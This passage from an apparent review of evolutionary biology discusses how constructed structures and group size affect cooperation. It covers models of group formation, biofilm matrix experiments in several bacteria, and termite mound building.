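Selection among groups can act only on such differences. Suppose a group's output per founder is 1 plus its share of cooperators, so an all-cooperator group produces twice as much as a group of free riders. If cooperators make up 50% of the whole population, average output is 1.5. If we ignore changes within groups for now, the cooperators' share of the population rises by the variance in their share among groups, divided by 1.5. It reaches 54.2% with groups of 4, but only 50.4% with groups of 40.

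Free riding within groups has the opposite effect. If it reduces the cooperators' share by an average of two percentage points, their overall share still rises by about 2.2 points in the small groups but falls by about 1.6 in the large ones. The real difference would be somewhat larger, because small groups are more often all of one type, and free riders in such groups have nobody to exploit.

The average cooperator belongs to a more cooperative group than the average free rider does, and the difference is larger when groups are small. If half the population cooperates and groups have 4 founders, 62.5% of the founders in an average cooperator's group cooperate, counting the cooperator itself, compared with 37.5% in an average free rider's group. In groups of 40, the figures are 51.25% and 48.75%. The difference equals one divided by the group size, which is also a measure of relatedness among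 the founders. This is why Powers and colleagues say that selection among groups and selection for helping kin explain their results equally well.

### Where the feedback fails

The formula also explains why the two versions of the model reached the same outcome in different ways. The variance depends on P as well as n, and it is close to zero when cooperators are very rare. In groups of 20, it is about 0.007 if 16.67% of the population cooperates, but only 0.0005 if 1% does.

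In the snowdrift game, there were always enough cooperators for slightly smaller groups to do slightly better, so preferred size fell from the start. In the prisoner's dilemma, reducing the founding size by one made no difference to cooperation as long as groups had more than six founders. Preferred size therefore drifted at random until a mutant appeared that preferred five or fewer, and that preference quickly took over. Powers and colleagues warn that small, cooperative groups might not evolve at all from a starting size much larger than 20, even though everybody would be better off in them.

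Drift is also easy to block. In further runs, larger groups had an advantage, such as better defence against predators, that levelled off at a size of about 20. Preferred size still fell and cooperation still rose in the snowdrift game, but neither happened in the prisoner's dilemma. So the loop fails in the harshest kind of dilemma unless groups are already small or a run of lucky mutations makes them small.

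One way around this obstacle is for less demanding forms of cooperation, which follow the snowdrift pattern, to shrink groups first, which could make more demanding forms possible. Powers and colleagues point to experiments in which yeast cells that secrete a shared enzyme followed that pattern. Outside structure could also help. Powers, Mills and colleagues argue in *Social Environment Construction Provides an Adaptive Explanation for New Levels of Individuality* that if a population is already partly divided, even a small genetic change in grouping is likely to increase cooperation. An ecological scaffold could therefore start the loop, and the members' own traits could then continue it.

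Ryan and colleagues describe a third route, in which cells stay together after dividing. A small mutation that makes cells stick together only occasionally still produces a few groups of clones, which helps cooperators far more than reducing every random group from 20 founders to 19. Plants, animals, fungi and two groups of algae became multicellular by staying together after division, so the obstacle in the 2011 model may matter less for them than it first appears.

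The 2011 model includes a preference for small groups, but nobody in it builds anything. It is still relevant to building because a physical product can determine group size. Powers and colleagues suggest that the amount of matrix that bacteria secrete may affect how many cells break off together to found a new colony. They proposed a test using siderophores, molecules that bacteria release to collect iron and that neighbours can also use. If an experimenter supplies plenty of iron, cooperation over siderophores becomes unnecessary, and the clumps that found new colonies should grow larger over many rounds. If iron becomes scarce again, the clumps should shrink. An evolved change in clump size should also take longer to reverse than a direct response to iron.

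### Building that pays for itself

Sometimes a shared structure needs no special grouping, because each builder benefits enough from its own work. In *The evolution of niche construction in social species*, Borger, Czuppon and Dammhahn simulated animals that share a breeding site for one generation and then disperse at random, so nobody inherits the site and the next generation has to start again. They had in mind species such as burying beetles, which often breed together and bury a mouse carcass as food for their young.

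Each of 5,000 individuals spends a fraction x of its energy on improving its site and the rest on reproduction. In the main runs, the site's quality starts at 0, each member adds its own x to it, and the best value is 0.9. If q is the quality after everybody has contributed, an individual's fitness is

W = (1 − (q − 0.9)²)(1 − x²).

Building evolved in simulated groups of every size tested, and no strain of complete free riders became established. The equation gives a stable effort of 0.9/(n + 1) for each member of a group of n. An animal on its own should spend 45% of its energy on building. In a group of three, each should spend 22.5%, for a total of 67.5%, and in a group of five, each should spend 15%, for a total of 75%. The simulated animals mostly spent somewhat less, but they too did less individually and more in total as group size increased. The pattern also held when sites varied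 in quality or when individuals differed in what suited them.

Borger and colleagues attribute the result to selection both within groups, where free riders outcompete their group-mates, and between groups, where those without free riders do better. That is a fair description, but the builders sacrifice very little. Reproduction falls by the square of the share of energy spent on building, so spending the first 10% reduces it by only 1%. When Borger and colleagues made the reduction proportional, so that spending 10% reduced reproduction by 10%, building evolved only if the site started far from ideal (at least 0.42 away, by their calculation). The same conditions applied to solitary animals and to groups. Building therefore starts when it would benefit an animal living alone, and living in a group only determines how much each animal builds.

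Free riding still has a mild effect here. In a group of three, each member evolves to put in 22.5% effort, slightly less than the roughly 27% that would be best for all of them. But the modellers created these groups, and the improved site disappears after one generation. The simulation shows how building together can benefit members, but it doesn't show that the result favours living in groups.

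Building can also change whether cooperation benefits the individual. Heydon (2026), in *Constructed Games*, gives the example of eastern gray squirrels, which bury nuts and steal one another's. Some squirrels also dig and cover several empty holes, and thieves waste time searching them. Suppose a nut is worth 2 and stealing one uses energy worth 1. Two honest squirrels get 2 each and two thieves get 1 each, but when a thief is paired with an honest squirrel, the thief gets 3 and the honest squirrel gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and thieves take over. If digging empty holes uses energy worth 0.1 and the holes always fool thieves, a thief who robs a digger loses 1 and gains nothing, so honest diggers take over.

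They don't stay in control, however. Once there are no thieves, digging holes is a waste of effort, and honest squirrels that don't dig replace those that do. Thieves can then return, which makes digging worthwhile again. The population repeats this cycle indefinitely and is honest most of the time. The honest squirrels that don't dig are free riders too, because the diggers keep thieves rare for everybody.

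Heydon also derives a rule for defences that work only some of the time. Digging spreads if its chance of success, p, exceeds what a squirrel loses by digging divided by what it gains when digging works. With thieves everywhere, that ratio is 0.1/2, so digging spreads if p is above 5%. Deterring theft requires a much higher p. A thief gains (1 − p) × 2 − 1 from trying to rob a digger, which is negative only if p is above 0.5. This matches the simulations in *Constructed Games*, where cooperation held up as long as p was above 0.5. If p is between 5% and 50%, squirrels benefit from digging but don't deter theft. Each squirrel's holes also mainly protect its own nut, so they are more like a private defence than a shared one.

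*Negative niche construction favors the evolution of cooperation* (2016) uses a simulation to show that even harmful changes to the surroundings can help cooperators. Clusters of cooperators grow denser than clusters of free riders, so more mutations arise in them, including useful ones that have nothing to do with cooperation. Cooperation spreads along with these useful mutations until the population has adapted as well as it can. Then adapted free riders take over. But if the organisms keep changing their surroundings in ways that require further adaptation, the population never reaches that point, and cooperators can remain common or even invade. The changes help cooperation only indirectly, by favouring groups that adapt quickly.

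### Benefits that go to later generations

Building is harder to explain when much of the benefit comes after the builder's death. In a well-mixed population, these later benefits don't affect whether a gene for building spreads, because the individuals who receive them are no more likely than anyone else to carry the gene. Its spread depends on how many offspring its bearers have now. By the same logic, a gene that increases reproduction now can spread even if it eventually drives the population extinct.

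This changes when offspring tend to stay where they were born. Lehmann (2007), in *The evolution of trans-generational altruism*, considers a communal nest shared by N individuals. Building costs the builder C and gives the group a total benefit B in the current generation. A fraction λ of that benefit remains in each following generation, and a fraction m of the young leave for other groups. Building spreads if

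B / (N[1 − λ(1 − m)]) > C.

Suppose ten individuals share a nest, with B = 5 and C = 1. If the nest disappears each generation (λ = 0), the left side is 0.5 and building doesn't spread. If 90% of the benefit remains and 10% of the young leave, the left side rises to about 2.6, and building spreads easily. If half the young leave instead, it falls to 0.91, just below the required 1.

Relatives living at the same time cannot make up the difference in this model. Helping related neighbours benefits kin but also increases the competition that the helper's own offspring face, and the mathematician Peter Taylor showed in 1992 that these two effects cancel out in simple models with limited dispersal. Helping future relatives partly avoids this problem because they do not compete with the builder. Some movement is still necessary, because if nobody ever leaves, the heirs of a good nest compete only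 with one another for a fixed number of places, and the advantage disappears.

Lehmann's *The Adaptive Dynamics of Niche Constructing Traits in Spatially Subdivided Populations* (2008) extends this to effects that reach other groups as well as the builder's own. Building can evolve if the builder's loss is smaller than the sum of the benefits to all later individuals, with each benefit weighted by the probability that the recipient inherited the builder's gene. The same calculation applies to damage. Using up a resource may benefit an individual now, but selection can oppose it if that individual's own descendants suffer the shortage.

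By this measure, the shelter that an old termite mound gives to an unrelated colony counts for almost nothing, so it cannot explain why the builders made the mound. A burrow that passes to descendants can count for much more. The 2007 model also holds the rate of leaving fixed, so it cannot show whether a valuable nest would in turn select for young that stay at home. A full feedback loop would require that selection.

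### Can social behaviour favour less cooperative structures?

In the doctoral thesis *Social Niche Construction*, Powers (2010) argues that social behaviour can affect selection on grouping only by favouring more cooperative arrangements. That part of selection "cannot be in favour of the conditions for greater selfishness", Powers writes, because cooperation by definition raises average fitness. A structure associated with more cooperation must therefore do better, other things being equal.

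The claim covers only the part of selection that comes from social behaviour. It is consistent with the possibility that large groups may evolve because they are safer, and that squirrels may stop digging because it takes energy. *Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game* (Király, Varga and Garay, 2026) gives another example in the expected direction. It models predators that hunt in pairs and whose payoffs depend on a physical trait as well as on behaviour. As the trait evolves, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma into one in which cooperating is the best choice.

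Division of labour is harder to reconcile with the claim. Suppose that two partners who do different jobs get 1.5 each, two who both do job A get 1 each, and two who both do job B get nothing. In a well-mixed population, three quarters of individuals end up doing job A, and the average payoff is 1.125. If individuals only ever meet others who do the same job, job A takes over and the average falls to 1. Selection would therefore oppose a trait that brought similar individuals together, although the same trait allows cooperation to survive in a prisoner's dilemma. Ryan and colleagues discuss such games and say that it is inappropriate to call either job cooperation. That saves the claim partly by definition, and the claim then predicts which kind of grouping will evolve only if one already knows what the members gain from each other.

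Free riders that move between groups are a more serious problem. Powers and colleagues cite a 2008 model by Hochberg, Rankin and Taborsky in which selfishness can become linked to a greater tendency to leave. Moving benefits a free rider because it can exploit one group and then another, and its movements mix the population and make cooperation harder. The thesis seems to rule this out.

It doesn't happen in the 2011 model because individuals with the same preference group together, so free riders that prefer large groups mostly end up with other free riders. They cannot enter a small group of cooperators while keeping their own habits. Ryan and colleagues state the underlying condition that a trait must change the game for its bearers and not for the whole population. They accept that traits which make cooperation harder could exist, but set them aside as less relevant to the origin of new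 kinds of individual.

The claim is therefore reasonable for traits whose effects stay with the individuals that have them, such as sister cells' tendency to stick together, but much weaker for a burrow, mound or food store that outsiders can enter. Such a structure benefits anyone who gets in, and social behaviour can favour traits for getting in as readily as traits for building.

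## Does a biofilm's matrix favour the cells that build it?

Bacteria are good subjects for testing whether non-builders benefit from a shared structure, because researchers can delete the genes for building it and let the altered cells compete with builders. Many of these tests use biofilms, communities of microbes that stick to a surface or to one another. The cells secrete a matrix, a mesh of sugars, proteins and DNA that holds the biofilm together. *Three faces of biofilms* (Penesyan, Paulsen and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that 40% to 80% of the world's bacteria and archaea live in biofilms.

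Much of the evidence comes from *Vibrio cholerae*, the bacterium that causes cholera and also lives in the sea. The main ingredient of its matrix is a sugar polymer, VPS. The protein RbmA ties cells to each other, and two more proteins, Bap1 and RbmC, fix the biofilm to the surface and bind to the VPS. Mutants that cannot secrete VPS also lose most of the matrix proteins, because the proteins have nothing to bind to. This makes the mutants convenient free riders for experiments.

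A biofilm's matrix could favour the cells that build it by drawing in water and nutrients, keeping outsiders out, holding digested food near the cells whose enzymes broke it down, or keeping relatives together. Researchers have tested each of these possibilities, and the results often depend on where the biofilm grows.

### Swelling, and pushing others aside

A matrix packed with polymer draws in water by osmosis, and the water carries nutrients. Yan, Nadell and colleagues (2017), in *Extracellular-matrix-mediated osmotic pressure drives Vibrio cholerae biofilm expansion and cheater exclusion*, studied this on agar, a jelly that holds the bacteria's food. Soft agar releases water more readily than firm agar. After two days, colonies of matrix producers were about three times as wide on soft agar (0.6%) as on firm agar (1.5%). Colonies of mutants without VPS were the same size on both.

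To separate swelling from growth, Yan and colleagues grew colonies on thin membranes and then floated the membranes on liquid food overnight. The producers' colonies widened by 16% at 4°C, where cells hardly divide, and by 38% at 37°C, where they could also grow. Colonies without VPS did not expand at either temperature.

They then put equal numbers of producers and non-producers on the same spot and left them for two days. On firm agar, the non-producers overgrew the producers and left them in the starved centre of the colony, and the producers' share fell from about 50% to 25%. On soft agar, the producers pushed the non-producers out to the edge, and the producers' share rose to about 71%. Yan and colleagues think that the polymer binds to the cell that made it and to its nearest neighbours, which are mostly its relatives because cells in a colony cannot move far. They think that when the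 polymer swells, these related cells push other cells away. Making matrix therefore raised a cell's reproductive success on soft agar and lowered it on firm agar, and the bacteria had not made either surface.

Outsiders may also arrive after a biofilm has formed. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues gave swimming non-producers ten minutes to get into an established underwater biofilm. Their numbers fell by more than two thirds within the first 3 micrometres of depth, little more than the length of a cell. When the biofilm lacked RbmA, its cells sat further apart, and non-producers got more than 30 micrometres in. Adding a large sugar polymer to the surrounding liquid drew water out of this looser biofilm and squeezed its cells together, and it then kept most non-producers out. The barrier therefore seems to be tight packing, which doesn't require the cells to recognise non-producers.

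The producers in all these tests carried a mutation that makes them constantly secrete large amounts of matrix. Ordinary *V. cholerae* adjusts how much it makes, so these results may be better evidence of what a thick matrix can do than of what a typical one does.

### Keeping digested food close

*V. cholerae* feeds on chitin, the material in crab and shrimp shells, by secreting enzymes that break it into soluble sugars, which any nearby cell can absorb. In *Solutions to the Public Goods Dilemma in Bacterial Biofilms*, Drescher, Nadell and colleagues (2014) mixed normal cells with mutants that lacked the two main enzymes. These free riders could still make matrix, so the experiments test whether the matrix protects a different public good.

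In shaken flasks of chitin flakes, enzyme makers grew about 4% more slowly than free riders when they made up more than a fifth of the starting population. In still water, where both types could settle on the flakes, the enzyme makers' share of the population rose when they were rare and fell when they were common. Spacing the first cells about 350 micrometres apart did not protect the enzyme makers from free riders, because the sugars released from the chitin diffused throughout the chamber in less than five hours and the competition lasted 180 hours.

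When Drescher and colleagues gave both strains the matrix-overproducing mutation, the enzyme makers now won whatever their initial share. Cells in a thick biofilm absorb nearly all the sugar before it can escape. According to a model based on measurements from the experiments, going from one layer of cells to five cuts the leak by a factor of 100,000. *Cooperative environmental engineering via biofilm formation can stabilize consumer-resource systems*, from December 2025, describes this effect as partial privatisation and argues that it can help cooperative populations survive free riders.

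Mutants that overproduced matrix also arose on their own during the experiments, and selection strongly favoured them. In one population that began as an equal mixture, three patches grew well, all dominated by enzyme makers that had acquired mutations for thick biofilms. This looks a lot like social niche construction, because making more matrix kept the cooperators' benefits among themselves, and the builders and the cooperative trait spread together.

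The enzyme makers also won from every starting share in ordinary, thinner biofilms when Drescher and colleagues ran water over them at 13 to 2,100 micrometres per second. The current carried loose sugar away, so only cells close to working enzymes got much of it. Particles sinking through the sea experience similar flow. Thick biofilms may also make it harder for cells to leave, which could explain why only some natural strains of *V. cholerae* have mutations that produce them.

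### Trails that gather cells

Cells have to collect in one place before they can form a biofilm. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of lung infections in people with cystic fibrosis, crawls over surfaces by extending and retracting hair-like pili, leaving a trail of a sticky sugar polymer called Psl. Zhao, Tseng and colleagues (2013), in *Psl trails guide exploration and microcolony formation in Pseudomonas aeruginosa biofilms*, photographed a 67-micrometre-wide square of glass every three seconds and used software to track every cell on it.

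In five hours, normal cells visited about 55% of the surface, while mutants without Psl visited about 79%. The normal cells visited less of the surface because they kept returning to places other cells had already visited. Over much of the range, the number of spots visited N times was roughly proportional to N^−2.9, so spots with twice as many visits were about 7.5 times rarer. In a strain with adjustable Psl production, the exponent went from −3.3 at the lowest setting to −1.9 at the highest. At −1.9, spots with twice as many visits were only about 3.7 times rarer, so visits were more concentrated in a few places.

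Zhao and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop. Cells are more likely to move towards Psl, and they deposit more of it when they get there. A simulation based on this rule reproduced the pattern, which persisted even when the simulated cells never divided. The spots with the most Psl became the sites of microcolonies, clusters of up to about 50 cells that are the first stage of a biofilm.

Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in the environment, where one individual's work prompts the next one's. The entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the idea in 1959 to explain how termites build. Gloag, Turnbull and Whitchurch (2015), in *Bacterial Stigmergy*, apply it to Psl trails and several other cases. *Myxococcus xanthus* cells turn onto slime trails left by others and thicken them as they pass. *P. aeruginosa* cells spreading between jelly and glass follow furrows that earlier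 cells have pressed into the jelly. DNA in the matrix helps keep those cells aligned, and when researchers added an enzyme that destroys this DNA, the usual network of paths did not form.

The surroundings also affect how much trail the cells lay. *Mucin promotes Psl production and surface exploration in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (2026) reports that mucin, the main protein in mucus, increased the amount of Psl on the surface within about an hour, except at the highest concentration tested.

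Trails bring together cells that need not be close relatives. Zhao and colleagues traced the ancestry of the cells in one normal microcolony and found 20 lineages. A microcolony of cells that overproduced Psl came mostly from a single lineage. In the overproducing strain, both daughter cells stayed put after a division about three times as often as in the normal strain. A passing cell that made no Psl could presumably use a thin trail too, so the early stage of building looks more open to free riders than the later stage, when thick deposits keep related cells together.

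### What happens when free riders get in

Free riders, cells that produce no matrix, can weaken a *Salmonella* biofilm. In still broth, *Salmonella* forms a floating film held together largely by cellulose and by protein fibres called curli. In *Infiltration of Matrix-Non-producers Weakens the Salmonella Biofilm and Impairs Its Antimicrobial Tolerance* (2015), Srinandan, Elango and colleagues mixed normal cells with an equal number of mutants that lacked the gene for switching on matrix production. After three days, normal cells alone had formed a wrinkled film that could hold more than 1.2 grams of glass beads, while the mixture had formed a smooth, fragile film with a lower dry weight.

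The mixed film also gave its members less protection. An hour in the antibiotic ciprofloxacin had little effect on the normal film but reduced the number of living cells in the mixed film more than 20-fold. Bleach had a similar effect at higher doses. In mice, bacteria from mixed films were slower to infect the liver and spleen.

Yet normal cells occupied about four times as much of the mixed film as the mutants did, and the mutants mostly sat around the edges of the normal clusters. Ciprofloxacin also harmed the mutants about three times as much. So free riders such as these mutants can ruin a structure for everybody while doing worse than the builders inside it. In gently shaken liquid, where cells made matrix but gained little from it, the mutants grew better than normal cells in the later stages.

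Timing also mattered. Mutants that arrived while the film was forming weakened it, but those added on the third day had no measurable effect on its strength. Srinandan and colleagues suspected that cellulose was keeping the later arrivals out, so they repeated the test with a film whose cells could make curli but no cellulose. This time more mutants got in, and the film lost weight. Cellulose seems to be both the main public good in this biofilm and a barrier to outsiders, though it can keep them out only once the cells have made it.

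The floating cellulose mats of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, used in the vial experiments on group reproduction, are more vulnerable. *Privatization of Biofilm Matrix in Structurally Heterogeneous Biofilms* (Otto, Martin and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier experiment in which mutants that made no matrix evolved and exploited such a mat until it collapsed.

The difference between floating mats and *V. cholerae* colonies on soft agar may be partly mechanical. A colony on a solid surface can push free riders to its edge and keep growing. A floating mat has to support the free riders inside it, which add load but no strength. If the mat fails, builders and free riders both lose their oxygen. McNally and Brown (2015), in *Building the microbiome in health and disease*, classify matrix production as adaptive niche construction, meaning that selection favoured it because of its effect on the surroundings.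 But they also note that a biofilm can change local conditions so much that the lineages that first built it die out there.

A biofilm doesn't automatically protect the other things its members share, either. *Quorum-sensing and cheating in bacterial biofilms* (Popat, Crusz and colleagues, 2012) studied *P. aeruginosa* mutants that did not take part in the chemical signalling cells use to coordinate production of several public goods. These mutants made biofilms thinner, less dense and easier to kill with antibiotics. They also reduced population growth more in biofilms than in free-swimming cultures. Because the signal controls many products, this is weaker evidence about the matrix itself than the *Salmonella* results.

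### When is the matrix private?

A matrix is effectively private when its molecules stay close to the cell that made them and the neighbouring cells are its relatives. It is open to free riders when the molecules drift, or when unrelated cells can settle among the builders before the structure closes. One biofilm can contain both private and open parts.

*A Communal Bacterial Adhesin Anchors Biofilm and Bystander Cells to Surfaces* (2011) shows that *V. cholerae* cells can use some matrix proteins made by their neighbours. Cells that could make neither Bap1 nor RbmC still joined a biofilm when they grew alongside cells that made these proteins. Cells did not share VPS, the polysaccharide that holds the biofilm together, in this way. A cell can therefore free ride more easily on the proteins that attach the biofilm to a surface than on VPS.

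In *Bacillus subtilis* the pattern is reversed, with the sugar shared and the protein private. Otto and colleagues mixed normal cells with mutants that lacked either the main sugar polymer or TasA, a protein that forms fibres. The mutants without the sugar did as well as normal cells in the floating film and better in the liquid underneath. Those without TasA did worse than normal cells in the film. How far a molecule travels from the cell that made it seems to matter more than what it is made of.

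Otto and colleagues also found partial privatisation among cells with identical genes. *B. subtilis* cells switch their matrix genes on and off, so at any moment only some are making matrix. When the researchers shook films more than a day old with glass sand, the films broke into loose cells and tough clumps. The clumps contained a larger share of cells with their matrix genes on. These films had no free-riding mutants to keep out, so some privatisation may be a physical side effect of making something sticky. If so, it could have existed before selection produced any defence against free riders.

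Whether matrix producers win also depends on the direction food comes from. *Impact of spatial distribution on the development of mutualism in microbes* (2014) summarises simulations in which producers grow slowly at first but later push their descendants towards oxygen or nutrients. The producers outcompete non-producers as long as conditions are better on one side of the biofilm than on the other. If the supply is equal everywhere, being pushed gives the descendants no advantage, and the non-producers win because they grow faster.

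### A surface where the usual matrix is mostly missing

Most laboratory biofilms grow on glass, plastic or agar. In *Predator–prey dynamics of Vibrio cholerae on chitin suggest an alternative mode*, Holt, Miller and colleagues (2026) compared *V. cholerae* biofilms on glass with those on chitin, one of the bacterium's natural foods. They grew the biofilms for three days in slowly flowing liquid, then exposed them for two hours to *Bdellovibrio bacteriovorus*, a small bacterium that enters other bacteria and digests them.

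On glass, the predators killed cells around the outside of the biofilm but had little effect on its total size. On chitin, they got into most of the interior, and the biofilm shrank compared with ones that had no predators. The cells on chitin were further apart, which helped the predators get in. Holt and colleagues simulated a ball of cubes, each about as wide as a predator, and filled a share of them at random with prey. They checked whether an open path led from the outside to the centre. As the share of filled cubes rose, such paths disappeared, and the pattern roughly matched the risk of attack in the real biofilms.

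Staining showed that biofilms on chitin contained far less VPS, RbmA, Bap1 and RbmC than those on glass, which explained their looser packing. To check whether the surface or the food was responsible, the researchers put chitin flakes in a chamber and also supplied dissolved sugar. Cells on the chitin still made much less RbmA than cells elsewhere in the same chamber. Mutants that could not secrete VPS grew about as well on chitin as normal cells. Mutants without a particular kind of pilus grew less, so pili probably help hold cells together there.

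When Holt and colleagues introduced a mutation that makes cells overproduce matrix, the cells on chitin packed together more tightly and the predators stayed on the outside. Removing the matrix polysaccharide VPS from this strain made it vulnerable again, at least at first. This is good evidence that the matrix protects the cells that make it.

The same mutation caused both the producers' win on soft agar and the thick biofilms that kept sugar from free riders. Some natural strains carry mutations with a similar effect, so these results are relevant outside the laboratory. But if ordinary *V. cholerae* makes little matrix on chitin, it probably relies more on flowing water than on thick biofilms to keep the sugar for enzyme makers. The non-producers also competed better against normal cells on chitin than on glass. Because bacterial strains differ in how they regulate their matrix, repeating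 the predator experiment with several natural strains would be useful.

The matrix keeps predators out of the biofilm's interior, but it also seems to help them stay nearby. On glass, predators remained attached to normal biofilms for days but gradually disappeared from biofilms without VPS.

### Does selection act on biofilms or only on their cells?

Selection on cells is enough to explain all the competition results above, in which cells that make matrix leave either more or fewer descendants than cells that don't. Whole biofilms might also compete and reproduce, in which case selection could favour a matrix because it helped a biofilm to found more biofilms.

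In 2013 the philosophers Marc Ereshefsky and Makmiller Pedroso used biofilms to test theories of biological individuality. Penesyan and colleagues, who review the debate, list many of the features that make a biofilm look like an organism. Its cells divide up work. In *B. subtilis*, some swim, some make matrix and others turn into spores. They respond to shared chemical signals, and water channels carry nutrients through the interior. One study found that *B. subtilis* biofilms develop through distinct stages, much as embryos do.

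None of this shows that biofilms have heredity, and Ellen Clarke doubts that they do. Clarke thinks selection acts on the microbial cells, not on the community. Natural biofilms usually contain several species and pick up new members as they grow. Some lineages can do well while others in the same biofilm do badly, and lineages may separate when the biofilm breaks up.

Pedroso replies that biofilms can inherit their composition without starting from a single cell. Clumps containing several species can break off and settle together, so a new biofilm starts with part of the old mixture. Recruitment isn't random either, because cells of some species bind to particular partners. Some writers therefore treat biofilms as borderline individuals and compare them to lichens, in which a fungus and an alga may travel together or separate and rejoin.

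How much heredity clumps provide depends on how many founders come from elsewhere. Suppose half the biofilms in a pond are 80% species A and the other half are 20% species A, a difference of 60 percentage points. If a fraction m of the founders of each new biofilm comes from the general mixture in the water, which is 50% species A, the expected difference between the offspring of the two types is

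60 × (1 − m) percentage points.

If 10% of founders are outsiders, 54 points of the difference remain. If 90% are, only 6 points remain, and almost none after another round. Pedroso's argument about clumps holds in the first case and Clarke's objection holds in the second, so measuring m, the share of founders who are outsiders, in natural biofilms would do more to resolve the disagreement than further argument about definitions.

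Selective recruitment supports Pedroso's argument less than it seems to, because it provides heredity only if biofilms differ in which partners they attract and pass on that difference. If every biofilm attracts the same partners, a new one will resemble its parent, but no more than it resembles any other biofilm.

Some evidence suggests that cells leave in groups. *Surface remodeling and inversion of cell-matrix interactions underlie community recognition and dispersal* (2025) reports that as a *V. cholerae* biofilm ages, its cells make less VPS and an enzyme trims what is on their surfaces. The matrix then begins to repel the cells instead of holding them, so they can leave in clumps more easily. The study covered only one species, so it doesn't show that mixtures of species stay together.

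Experiments can also select for life in biofilms without making biofilms compete. Steenackers, Parijs and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations*, describe an experiment in which *Burkholderia cenocepacia* grew on plastic beads for about 1,500 generations. At each transfer, the experimenters moved a colonised bead to a tube of fresh beads, so only cells that could attach, leave and attach again had descendants in the next round. Selection on individual cells could account for any improvement. In the *P. fluorescens* vials, by contrast, whole groups competed because the experimenters replaced failed lineages with copies of successful ones.

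Clarke's position is more convincing for mixed biofilms that recruit many cells from their surroundings. For a biofilm that grows from one cell or a clump of clones, the two sides disagree more about terminology than about what happens. Even if biofilms are not individuals, a matrix can favour life in groups by favouring the cells that make it.

Another kind of inheritance would pass on the matrix itself. Of the experiments described here, the Psl trails come closest, because later cells use material that earlier ones left behind. But the later cells belonged to the same population and arrived within hours, often while the cells that made the trail were still nearby. The latecomers in the *Salmonella* and *V. cholerae* tests met biofilms that were still full of living cells. None of these experiments removed the cells that had built a biofilm and then let new ones settle in the matrix.

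To test whether an existing matrix favours the cells that produce it, researchers could remove or kill the cells, leave the matrix in place, and add equal numbers of producers and non-producers, with a bare surface for comparison. If both types gained equally, the old matrix would be like an abandoned termite mound, useful to whoever moved in. The inherited matrix would favour matrix-making only if producers gained more, for example because they could repair it and close it against latecomers.

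## Do nests and mounds hold insect colonies together?

Termites build their mounds without a plan or a supervisor. In *Bi-layered architecture facilitates high strength and ventilation in nest mounds of fungus-farming termites*, Zachariah, Singh and colleagues (2020) studied *Odontotermes obesus*, a fungus-growing species found across India. Its workers mix moist soil with their own secretions to make small balls, which merge into an almost solid mass once in place. The finished mound can be a thousand times the size of a termite, so building it requires some way of getting many termites to put their soil in useful places.

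Pierre-Paul Grassé's explanation was stigmergy, in which each deposit prompts the next, as with the bacterial trails. A chance lump of soil can then grow into a pillar or a wall. According to *Revisiting stigmergy in light of multi-functional, biogenic, termite structures as communication channel* (Oberst, Lai and colleagues, 2020), Grassé thought that builders also respond to their surroundings and to one another.

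In computer models, simple rules can produce complex nests. Penn and Turner (2018), in *Can we identify general architectural principles that impact the collective behaviour*, describe a simulation of the nest of *Apicotermes*, a termite whose galleries wind around spiral ramps. The simulated termites only moved earth from the floor of a gallery to its ceiling, following rules that researchers had first written for an ant, with different settings. This was enough to produce the ramps.

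The physiologist Scott Turner, who co-wrote that paper, thinks that stigmergy in Grassé's sense mainly explains how termites repair damage. In Turner's account, a colony keeps dismantling and rebuilding its mound in response to conditions inside. *Macrotermes* termites favour still air with steady levels of oxygen, carbon dioxide and moisture. If a hole in the wall lets in gusts, workers remodel the mound until conditions settle again. This can take months or years, longer than any of the workers live. Species also differ in what they respond to. Penn and Turner attribute the tall spire on *M. michaelseni* mounds to a stronger response to moisture, and its absence from *M. natalensis* mounds to a greater reliance on stigmergy and repair.

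The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Oberst and colleagues define stigmergy as indirect communication through any change to the environment, which arguably includes a draught from a broken wall. Penn and Turner accept that models with simple agents can include air currents, and call the remaining difference partly philosophical. They believe that a colony strives for the conditions it prefers, while simulated agents only follow rules. The building behaviour they describe doesn't seem to require such striving. In both accounts the existing structure affects what the next workers do, so the mound helps coordinate the colony as well as shelter it.

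### What a mound does for its colony

Zachariah and colleagues cut samples from one abandoned *O. obesus* mound and six occupied ones. The core of the abandoned mound was up to 35–40% stronger than the buttresses around its edge, which were more porous and let air through more easily. Walls were 5 to 15 centimetres thick near the centre but only about 2 centimetres thick in the buttresses, where pits left as little as 5 millimetres between the inside and the open air. The core therefore provides most of the strength, while most of the ventilation happens at the edge. Humidity inside stays above 98%, probably partly because the porous outer layer keeps moisture in, as mulch does on a field.

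The mound is also far stronger than it needs to be to stand. A safety factor is the number of times weaker a material could become before the structure failed. Zachariah and colleagues calculated a factor of 46 or 113 for an occupied mound, depending on the shape they assumed, compared with 1 to 2 for most human construction. They considered only the mound's own weight, so wind and rain would reduce the margin. The abandoned mound's strength did not depend on a living colony. Its safety factors were slightly higher, perhaps because its soil was drier.

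Conditions inside a mound do depend on the colony. Fungus-growing termites eat a fungus, *Termitomyces*, that they grow on combs made from their own faeces. It needs humid air and a nearly constant temperature. *Need for shared internal mound conditions by fungus-growing Macrotermes* (Seymour, Korb and colleagues, 2023) reports that *Macrotermes bellicosus* nests in the West African savannah stay at about 30°C and vary by less than 2°C over a day or a year. In cooler, open forest, even large colonies keep their nests at only 26–28°C, and they reproduce less successfully. *Termite-engineered microbial communities of termite nest structures* (Li and Greening, 2022) reports that other fungi overrun the combs when there are no termites to tend them. A colony that moves into an abandoned mound therefore inherits walls and tunnels but has to grow its own fungus.

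Turner calls the mound and its colony an "extended organism". In this view, the mound is an organ that the colony uses to regulate its air and moisture, and is as much alive as the termites. The idea draws on niche construction and on a rival account, the extended phenotype. It describes an occupied mound well. Within 24 hours, termites filled the holes that Zachariah and colleagues had drilled, and *M. bellicosus* changed the shape of its mounds after the surrounding trees had gone. The comparison is weaker once the colony dies, because an organ decays with its body while a mound can remain standing and house another species.

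That claim is also about what the mound does now. Whether mounds make colony life more common is a harder question, but temperature control is relevant to it. Small colonies keep their temperature less steady than large ones because they have fewer bodies to produce heat and their mounds are still fragile. The benefits of a mound therefore seem to grow with group size, as one would expect if mounds favoured living in groups.

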